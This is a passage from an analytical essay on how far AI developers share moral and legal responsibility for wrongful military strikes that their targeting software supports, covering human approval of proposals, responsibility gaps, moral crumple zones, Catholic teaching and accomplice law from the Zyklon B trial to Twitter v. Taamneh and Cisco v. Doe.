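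None of these experiments tested serving targeting officers on the systems they use, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold in war. Armies could measure the effect themselves by inserting false targets into the lists their officers review in exercises, just as airports test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into scans of real bags. If officers caught 6 of 20 planted errors (an invented figure) and the software were wrong in 10% of its proposals, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender, then 100 of every 1,000 proposals would be wrong and officers would approve about 70 of those. An approval rate could not reveal this, because officers would approve everything if they checked nothing or if the list were perfect.

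## Does human approval reduce the developer's responsibility?

Suppose a developer's model proposes a house as a target, an officer approves the strike, and the bomb kills a family. The developer may reply that the officer is responsible because the officer made the decision. An officer's approval might change four different things: who the wrongdoer is, how close the developer's help is to the killing, how likely a wrongful strike is, and whom people can hold to account afterwards. For example, if the officer signs every proposal without reading it, investigators can identify who approved the strike, but the approval does not make wrongful strikes less likely.

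### Who the wrongdoer is

The developer's best defence is that someone else made a free and informed choice between its help and the harm. Suppose the model correctly reports that a rebel commander has left his house and that only his wife and children are inside. The officer checks the drone pictures and orders the strike anyway, to punish the commander. The officer has murdered the family, and the developer has at most cooperated in the killing. The difference matters because a good enough reason can sometimes justify material cooperation, but never murder.

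Anglo-American criminal law contains a similar idea, the autonomy doctrine, which holds that one person's free and intentional act breaks the moral connection between an earlier person's act and the harm. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, rejects it as a moral rule. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved. Stringer expects an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result, and Omar freely decides to kill him. Blomberg compares this with Stringer firing a gun that has an 80% chance of killing Mouzone. He holds Stringer equally to blame for the killing in both cases, and Omar fully to blame in the first. On this view, an officer can be fully to blame for a decision without reducing the developer's blame.

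Most developers, unlike Stringer, don't intend the killing. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrong is also to blame, though not fully. He doesn't argue for this at length. The casuists' method supports him, because a cooperator by definition helps someone else who chooses to do wrong. In the old case, the master freely climbed the ladder, and that did not excuse the servant who carried it.

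The defence is weakest when the model mislabels a building, because even a careful officer won't catch the error, and the developer is responsible for any carelessness that caused it. So human approval protects a developer better against blame for a customer's malice than against blame for its own model's mistakes. Amodei's appeal to the human's final decision would have been a fairly good answer if a commander had knowingly bombed the school in Minab, but a poor one if Claude had labelled the school a barracks, which nobody has shown it did.

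### How close the developer's help is

Under Melina's test, an approver's further decision can move a developer from taking part in an unjust attack to helping prepare it. But approval doesn't change what the developer supplied. A target's name, his address and a time when he will be at home are just as specific to one killing after an officer approves it as before.

The developer's distance from a strike also depends on how much the officer decides. An officer who spends an hour on the original intercepts makes a substantial judgement before the strike. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man, as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender, adds very little to a decision mostly made by whoever set the minimum score.

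If army officials set that score, a human choice still comes between the developer and the strikes, but it is made before the approval. In the 2026 book chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler defends this kind of control, arguing that commanders exercise judgement when they design, authorise and constrain a system as well as when it fires. That is right about the general policy, but the official who sets a score knows nothing about the particular farmer it will put on the list.

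If the developer's engineers set the threshold score, perhaps because the customer wanted a list of convenient length, they helped decide who would die, and their employer is more involved in the strikes than its contract suggests. A developer should at least make the customer choose such thresholds and give it an estimate of how many people each choice would wrongly include.

### How likely a wrong becomes

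Approval lowers the chance of a wrongful strike only if the approver catches mistakes, and the number of proposals matters as much as the share of mistakes caught. In the table below, one proposal in ten is wrong, and officers approve every correct proposal.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Proposals a day | Wrong proposals | Share caught | Wrong strikes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working without the software | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
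| Software with equally careful review | 1,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Software with hurried review | 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Software with the review needed to match the old total | 1,000 | 100 | 95% | 5 |

A human approves every strike in all four cases, but hurried review of the longer list leads to fourteen times as many wrong strikes as the old arrangement. The army also hits ten times as many real targets, which counts in the software's favour if the war is just. Still, the developer can't claim that human approval has kept the danger to civilians from increasing.

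Human approval can even increase the danger, because commanders may accept a less reliable system if they believe someone will catch its errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar criticism, that human oversight may serve mainly to legitimise imperfect AI systems.

### The responsibility gap

A human approver also seems to solve a problem philosophers have discussed for two decades, that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A machine's maker transfers control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect. If someone burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

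It is harder to assign responsibility for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the maker could not have predicted this and the owner did not choose it, Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

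*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It would be unfair to blame its programmers, who could not control or predict the choice, or the commander, since the aircraft chose its own target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear the blame. He thinks respect for enemies requires that somebody answer for their deaths, so using these weapons would be wrong.

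Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the pace of combat to push the human out of the decision. Even if the human stays, he thinks a version of the problem remains. For example, if a fighter pilot fires at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile, it is doubtful whether the pilot is responsible. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises the same concern about military software that only supports decisions.

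Matthias had also considered human checking, in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. He called it the "trivial solution" and dismissed it because the software was meant for places with no expert to check its diagnoses. Armies likewise buy targeting software partly so that they need fewer people.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms of robots, distinguishes several gaps: there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, nobody who can explain the decision, or nobody with the awareness and ability to prevent the harm. An officer's signature seems to provide someone to blame. But an officer who approved a score of 87 can't tell the dead man's family why it was 87, and in 20 seconds he could hardly have discovered that it was wrong.

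Several writers deny that there must be a responsibility gap. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. Filler blames any gap on "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He notes that the US Navy will relieve a captain of command for a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened. The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

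These replies are convincing about errors that a developer can foresee in general. A carmaker that knows one car in 10,000 has faulty brakes is responsible for selling the cars, even though it can't predict which one will crash. A developer that knows its model mislabels one building in ten is in the same position. Sparrow adds that if the makers disclose such a limitation, responsibility passes to those who use the weapon anyway. That seems right as long as the customer can act on the disclosure. A reviewer who is warned that "the model often mistakes water tankers for rocket launchers at dusk" knows what to check, but a warning that "the model may make mistakes" transfers almost no responsibility. A developer that conceals the error rate remains responsible.

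*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that someone could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of holding a prestigious office. A general who did this for a machine he couldn't control would be volunteering as a scapegoat. The idea is more useful if the person has some control. An executive at the developer who had to answer personally for the model's targeting errors would have a strong reason to ask about them.

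### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of its nearest operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. When one clogged, workers trying to clear it accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and a relief valve then jammed open. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in an important tank, so the operators relied on another reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. The Los Angeles Times ran the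 headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention fell on them rather than on the designers, managers and regulators who had put them in that position.

A targeting officer is in a similar position. After a wrongful strike, both the developer and the generals who demanded 1,000 targets a day can point to the officer's approval. Filler describes leaders who use software as a "moral car wash", so that violence feels technically authorised and nobody feels responsible for it. But an officer who knows that his approval is a formality, and keeps giving it, shares the blame with the people who put him in that position.

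An experiment gives some evidence of how responsible approvers feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. Six actions appeared on the screen, but an AI system let some people select only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

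The people with a single option could reject it, much as an officer can veto a strike, but they did so in only about 3% of their decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so they had little reason to do so. They also made better decisions than everyone else, because the AI system was always right until the last round. An officer whose software is wrong one time in ten would not have that advantage.

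Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that they held the developer less responsible when the human had a real choice. They were online volunteers judging an imaginary crash, and people's feelings about responsibility don't settle who is responsible. But an officer who feels that the software made the decision will probably check less carefully for its mistakes.

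### Relying on a formality

A developer that knows an army's review is a formality has to justify its help as though there were no approver. It may still have a good enough reason to help. Similarly, a pharmacist may normally trust a doctor's signature on a prescription, but not once she learns that he signs blank forms for his receptionist to fill in.

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was too unreliable. If human reviewers catch almost none of Claude's errors, the same objection applies to target selection support. Otherwise an army could satisfy the usage policy by having a clerk press "approve".

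Even if developers can't see how an army reviews its targets, they know that inadequate review is common. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, notes that time pressure and complexity may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". A developer can at least ask how many proposals each reviewer handles. If it sells a system on the promise of 5,000 targets a day, it already knows how many proposals the reviewers could face in total.

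The developer should judge the whole process, not just the final approval. It may find that human review works for fixed sites such as air bases but fails for lists of suspected militants. It can then support the first kind of work and refuse the second.

### Catholic arguments for human judgement

On 16 March 2026, fourteen Catholic moral theologians and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They argue against mass surveillance partly on grounds of privacy, which protects the relationships in which people confide in one another. They also argue that it violates *subsidiarity*, the Catholic principle that the smallest competent body should make a decision, by moving power from local communities to a remote authority.

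They argue against autonomous weapons from just war theory. Before any violent act, they say, a human must make "a particular judgment" about whether the force is proportionate, and another about whether it spares non-combatants. They consider these practical judgements that pattern matching can't replace, so they would oppose even a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon.

One objection to the theologians' argument is that a more accurate machine might kill fewer civilians. Filler, who also wants humans to keep responsibility, warns that a commander who rejects such a tool may be accepting avoidable deaths for the sake of moral safety. The theologians' argument is stronger about proportionality than about recognising targets, because no measurement can settle whether destroying a depot justifies killing its watchman, while software may be better than a tired soldier at recognising a tank.

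The theologians wrote about weapons without "meaningful human oversight", so they did not directly address software whose proposals a person approves. But an officer who only confirms that a target is a man fails their test even if he approves the strike, because he has not judged whether that particular strike is proportionate.

The fourteen never mention cooperation with evil, which is surprising because one of them, Rubio, had written a reassessment of that method. They may not have needed it, since they were defending a company's right to refuse, not deciding how much it could help. Charles Camosy, who organised the brief, comes closer in an interview, Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*. He argues that producers have an "ongoing moral relationship" to how people use their products. For example, he thinks a Catholic hospital whose pharmacy stocks contraceptive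 pills must make sure that patients use them only for approved medical purposes. A casuist would call this a question of cooperation, although Camosy doesn't use the word.

Two months later, Leo XIV addressed the subject in paragraphs 198 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, holding that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". The American bishops' summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), says that under paragraph 200 a human must be accountable through a clear chain of responsibility and lethal force must remain under "self-aware, responsible human control".

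Leo also holds accountable those who "design, train, authorize and employ" AI in war, so the developer and the officer who authorises a strike are both accountable. He does not say how to divide the blame between them, so the casuist still has to ask what each knew and how much each contributed. Leo also warns that technology makes conflict easier to start when it lets people attack without seeing a human face. That concern applies to an officer looking at a score as well as to an autonomous weapon.

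### When approval counts

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to prevent harm. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work, doesn't count as being able to change the outcome. They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. An overseer who can't meet those three is therefore a poor safeguard, and it is unfair to blame them.

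For targeting, these conditions suggest four practical tests. A fifth, on feedback, concerns what the developer can learn.

| Condition | How to test it | Sign that approval is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Plant false targets in exercises and measure how long reviewers need to catch most of them | Reviewers in real operations get much less time |
| Independent information | List what reviewers see that neither the model nor its source files supplied | They see only a label, a score and a summary |
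| Power to refuse | Follow what happens to refused targets and to the officers who refused them | The target goes to another officer until someone approves it |
| Records | Ask an outsider to reconstruct past decisions | Only the approval survives |
| Feedback to the developer | Ask the developer how often its model is wrong in use | It doesn't know |

Review time is the easiest to turn into a rule. If reviewers need 12 minutes to catch most planted errors (an invented figure), ten of them working twelve-hour shifts can properly review at most 600 proposals a day. The developer could build that limit into the software, though a customer with its own copy might remove it.

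To catch a model's mistake, a reviewer needs information that doesn't depend on the source of that mistake. A reviewer who checks the model's label against the same outdated file that caused the error will confirm it, however long he takes. At Minab, a recent photograph might have helped more than another hour with the old record.

A refusal rate is no more informative than an approval rate, so the planted targets matter here too. Officers' motives also matter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but satisfaction would have the opposite effect in a targeting cell whose officers got it from the number of strikes.

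The officer should record what he saw, how long he looked and why he agreed, before anyone knows the result. These records protect a careful officer from taking the blame for the system's errors and help investigators trace an error back to the developer. Filler rightly warns that recording a decision does not ensure that anyone answers for it, so somebody outside the unit must have the power to act on what the records show.

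An army could give the developer feedback without revealing secrets. For example, it could report that 40 of last month's 900 proposals were wrong and that most of the errors involved old building records, without naming any targets. The developer could then fix the model, warn other customers or withdraw. Without such reports, the developer can't know whether the human approval it relies on is working.

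When an army meets these conditions, approval lowers the developer's share of responsibility. Fewer of the model's errors lead to strikes, and a wrongful strike is more likely to be the officer's informed choice. But approval doesn't reduce the responsibility of a developer that shares the army's wrongful aim. If the developer built a model to find the most crowded buildings for a massacre, an officer who spent an hour carefully checking each one would only help the army carry it out.

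## When does the law treat a supplier as an accomplice?

A developer can share the blame for a strike without having broken any law. Most legal systems punish accomplices under a rule that English-speaking lawyers call *aiding and abetting*, which requires that the helper contributed to the crime and did so with a certain state of mind. These two requirements roughly match the casuists' questions about closeness and intention, but courts set the limits differently.

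### Contribution and state of mind

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that international tribunals usually ask whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime. The helper needs no agreement with the criminal, and may have acted long before the crime and far away from it. An electricity company that supplies a torture centre contributes a great deal, and it avoids prosecution mostly because of its state of mind.

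Courts disagree about which state of mind makes a helper guilty. Under a *knowledge* test, a helper is guilty if they deliberately give help that they know assists a crime. Under a *purpose* test, the helper must also aim to make the crime easier. The purpose test covers roughly what casuists call formal cooperation, while the knowledge test also covers a good deal of material cooperation. Grisez's gun store owner, who keeps selling to a contract killer only for profit, would be guilty under the knowledge test but probably not under the purpose test.

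The knowledge test is also stricter than the casuists' approach in one respect, because it has no obvious place for a proportionate reason for helping. A casuist might allow a company to keep supplying translation software to an army that beats some prisoners, if stopping would leave thousands of people hungry. A court would have to reach that result indirectly, for example by accepting a defence of necessity or finding that the help was not substantial.

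The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), adopts the purpose test. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Other tribunals have usually required only knowledge under customary international law (rules that bind states through their general practice). The Special Court for Sierra Leone applied that standard in 2013 when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had armed rebels in Sierra Leone.

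The difference is smaller than it looks. Coco points out that even under the purpose test, someone who assists a genocide need not share the killers' aim of destroying a people, but must know of it. Article 25(3)(d) of the same treaty also covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime, knowing that the group intends to commit it. Coco's example is a technology supplier that provides or maintains an AI system for a client it knows will use the system for crime. The ICC tries only individuals, though, so the defendant would be an executive or engineer, not the company.

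### The Zyklon B case

The best-known conviction of suppliers came long before the Rome Statute. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that sold Zyklon B, a cyanide-based gas for killing pests. Its customers included the SS, which used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. The prosecution charged the owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, with supplying the gas while knowing that it would kill people.

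The defendants said they believed the camps were disinfecting clothes and barracks. This was somewhat plausible, because the camps did that too. But a former bookkeeper testified that he had read a report of one of Tesch's business trips. According to him, officials had told Tesch they wanted a cleaner method than shooting Jews and burying them, and Tesch had suggested using the gas on people as the firm used it on vermin.

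The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure of three facts: the SS had gassed people with Zyklon B, the firm had supplied it, and the accused knew it was being used to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them that May. It acquitted Drosihn because no evidence showed that he could have influenced or stopped the deliveries.

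The court gave no written reasons, so lawyers rely on the judge advocate's advice, which did not require proof that the men wanted anyone dead. Zyklon B was an ordinary product with a lawful use. So if a developer knows that a particular customer is using its model for murder, it can't defend itself just by showing that the model is a general tool. But Tesch & Stabenow knew about one customer and one use, and developers seldom have such clear knowledge about any customer.

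### A service for billions of people

In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American law that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended its videos.

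In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the ISIS attack that killed their relative. The Court held that an accomplice must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, and the family did not allege that the gunman had used it to plan the attack. Leaving ISIS accounts open was mostly a failure to act, and the family identified no legal duty to close them. The Court reasoned that if knowledge alone were enough, any communications company that knew it had criminals among its customers would be liable for their crimes.

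The justices took their test from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch burgled houses for years while his partner, Linda Hamilton, kept the accounts and typed the letters for selling the stolen goods. When Welch killed a doctor during a burglary, the court held Hamilton liable for the death, though she had not known he would kill anyone, because she had knowingly helped a criminal business and violence was a foreseeable result. So a developer that did only the paperwork for a unit it knew to be criminal could still be liable.

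*Halberstam* lists six factors: the nature of the wrongful act, how much help the defendant gave, whether the defendant was present, the relationship between the two parties, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. A casuist would recognize most of these. The Supreme Court added that the less help the defendant gave, the stronger the evidence of a guilty mind must be, and vice versa.

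*Taamneh* gives good protection to a developer that knows only that some of its billion users are criminals, but less to one that keeps serving a user it has identified as dangerous. The Court also stressed that the platforms' algorithms treated all content alike and that the companies did little to screen it before users posted it. A chatbot, by contrast, writes a new answer for each user, and its developer often screens requests.

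A developer that looks for misuse learns things that plaintiffs can later use against it, while one that never looks can say it knew nothing. A casuist would blame the second developer for preferring ignorance. A court might too, since judges in criminal cases sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but plaintiffs would first have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

The Court also required a link to a specific wrong. Helping ISIS in general was not enough unless the help contributed to the Istanbul attack or was so pervasive that it assisted every ISIS attack. Families of people killed in a military strike whose records are secret, as at Minab, would find this link very hard to show.

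### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, faced a much more specific accusation. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese Communist Party banned in 1999, sued the company in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had won contracts to help build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, by promising to serve the party's *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against them. They also alleged that company files called believers "viruses" and that Cisco's engineers in California designed, and kept upgrading, software that identified believers from their internet activity. According to the plaintiffs, police used the system to find them and used information about their families to force them to renounce their faith.

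The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ended the case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, on 23 June. No court had tested the allegations, because judges at this stage assume they are true and ask only whether the law allows the claim. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring claims in federal courts over violations of international law. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under that statute, because that is Congress's job and such lawsuits interfere with foreign policy. Since the plaintiffs had no right under the statute to sue over the torture, they also had no right to sue Cisco for assisting it.

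One plaintiff, an American citizen, also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which covers anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this word does not cover people who only assist the torturer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disagreed and compared such helpers to a company that equips a torture chamber.

Cisco never disputed before the Supreme Court that international law prohibits aiding torture, and the justices did not decide whether Cisco had aided it. Sotomayor, with two colleagues, thought the fears about the Alien Tort Statute's effect on foreign policy were exaggerated. The American government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit. She also cited a study that found only 300 suits under the statute in its history up to 2022.

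The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* criticizes the ruling for preventing any effective examination of such claims under federal law. This is mostly right about foreign victims of a foreign government, though they may still have claims in other countries' courts or under state law. Americans can still sue over terrorism, and Congress could create a new right to sue. But an AI company that sells a surveillance system to a dictatorship faces much less legal risk from the people it helps to find than it did before June.

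### Coco's four scenarios

Coco uses four invented cases to test how international criminal law would handle crimes involving AI. All four involve people who work for a state, and the table also shows what would follow for a private company's staff.

| Scenario | Coco's view of the person | What would follow for a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber specialist corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that its autonomous weapons strike hospitals | He commits the crime himself, as if he had pulled a trigger | The corrupted system's developer is a victim of sabotage, and careless security is not a war crime |
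| A general deploys an autonomous weapon that he knows mistakes civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school | He may be guilty as a perpetrator where the law accepts recklessness | Staff who knowingly helped him may be accomplices, but only if his act was a crime |
| An engineer at an intelligence agency tunes a social media algorithm to promote posts inciting violence against a minority | The engineer may be guilty of instigation if the posts influenced the attackers | A company engineer who did the same would be in the same position |
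| An intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government detains them | The officer may be an accomplice under the knowledge test, but perhaps not under the purpose test | Executives who knew of the planned detentions would face the same uncertainty |

In the general's case, the supplier can be an accomplice only if the general committed a crime. The ICC normally requires intent and knowledge, so it might find that a reckless general committed none. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. Coco also describes a version of the case in which a data analyst hides the weapon's errors and a software engineer overrides its safeguards, both as part of a plan with the general that is virtually certain to lead to a crime. All three would then be joint perpetrators, which is a more serious form of responsibility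 than being accomplices.

Negligence is usually not enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. If a developer tests its model carelessly and the model labels a school as a barracks, the developer's staff will probably escape prosecution at the ICC, though a casuist would still blame them. Coco suggests that states could consider lowering the threshold to include negligence.

Coco's reasoning also implies that a developer could reduce its staff's legal risk by helping to remove human approval from attacks, which is the opposite of what most people want the law to encourage. An accomplice must help a person who commits a crime, and a machine can't commit one. If an officer knowingly approves an attack on civilians, the developer's staff may be accomplices to the officer's crime. But if a fully autonomous weapon carries out the same attack and nobody intended it, there may be no crime to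 assist.

### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to close this kind of gap by adapting existing rules. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, and they argue that when human review is a formality, blaming only the reviewer lets everyone else escape blame.

One of Scharf and Bazzy's proposals builds on *command responsibility*, under which a commander can be guilty of crimes that he should have known his subordinates were committing and failed to prevent or punish. It would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to train these systems, by designing and testing them properly, then monitor them and overrule them when necessary. If something went wrong, punishment would fall on the people responsible, not the software. Developers, procurement officers and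 operators would also count as commanders in practice, because the people who choose the training data and the minimum scores determine much of what a battlefield commander later sees.

This would be a large change for developers, because "should have known" is a negligence standard and could catch a company that never asked how often its model was wrong. But command responsibility also requires effective control. An engineer who sits beside targeting staff and can switch the system off may have that control, while Anthropic could neither see nor stop the Department's copies of Claude. Coco objects that a weapon cannot be a subordinate, because a subordinate must be capable of committing a crime. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intentions, so their label is best read as a list of duties for humans. Even on that reading, criminal judges are rightly reluctant to convict people by analogy.

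Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" that nobody prosecutes, and the people who knowingly contributed to it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader who had helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him under Article 25(3)(d) as an accessory, not a principal. They see this as a model for cases where people contribute to harm without directly intending it.

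The comparison with Katanga doesn't quite work. The article requires a group with a criminal purpose, and Katanga knew the purpose of the group he assisted. A developer that knows its model mislabels one person in ten knows that the army will probably kill some people by mistake, but that doesn't mean it knows the army plans a crime. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. That would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, as they intend, but it would also bring accessory liability close to punishment for negligence.

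They do have good reasons for not proposing a new treaty, since governments are unwilling to accept new limits on their armies and renegotiating the laws of war might weaken those laws. They also reject *strict liability*, which would punish people without proof of fault. Their list of duties seems more suitable for military contracts or lawsuits for damages than for criminal trials.

### Chatbots, images and civilian crimes

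Most people who misuse AI are civilians, and national law deals with them. Germany's test for accomplices differs from the American one. Suppose a user has an image model produce realistic pictures of child sexual abuse. Possessing such pictures is a crime in Germany even if no real child appears in them. Section 27 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally assists another person's intentional crime, and recognising that a crime is possible and accepting it can be enough to count as intent. German criminal law cannot be applied to companies, so a prosecutor would have to charge particular managers or engineers.

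If courts applied this test without limits, many ordinary businesses would be accomplices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has therefore set special rules for ordinary professional conduct. If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the supplier knows it, the supplier is an accomplice. If the supplier merely thinks a crime is possible, he normally isn't, unless the risk he recognised was so high that he effectively chose to support someone evidently inclined to commit a crime.

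Staff who offer a general image model with working filters should therefore be safe, even if they know that a few users will get around the filters. Someone who tunes a model for abusive images, or advertises it to people who want them, is almost certainly an accomplice and may be committing other crimes. The difficult case is a manager who learns that the filters fail every day and postpones fixing them because the fix would annoy paying customers. This becomes harder to call ordinary business as the filters fail more often and the service attracts more people who come because they fail.

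Someone harmed by a chatbot may be able to sue the developer for its own conduct, such as selling a carelessly designed product, rather than as an accomplice. This avoids much of the difficulty that defeated the family in *Taamneh*, because the plaintiff does not have to show that the developer joined in another person's crime. Such a claim also suits harms that involve no other wrongdoer, as when a chatbot tells a user to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

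### Tesch and Cisco

A casuist and the court would both condemn Tesch, even if they disagreed about whether he wanted the victims dead. If the bookkeeper told the truth, Tesch advised on how to kill people with the gas, and a casuist would call that formal cooperation. If Tesch only sold the gas, knowing what the SS did with it, a casuist might call his help material cooperation, but he sold it for revenue, which could not justify helping with mass murder. The casuist and the court might differ a little about Drosihn, because the casuist would also ask why he kept working there if he knew.

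Legal liability and moral blame differ in the Cisco case. If the allegations are true, the company's engineers built software to identify believers for a campaign to break their faith, and had to make sure that it did so reliably. On Grisez's account, they intended that part of the persecution even if they only wanted the contract, so no reason could justify their help. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because of who may create a right to sue, a question that doesn't depend on what Cisco did. A developer that built a similar system today would be just as much to blame, though it would run little risk of such a lawsuit.
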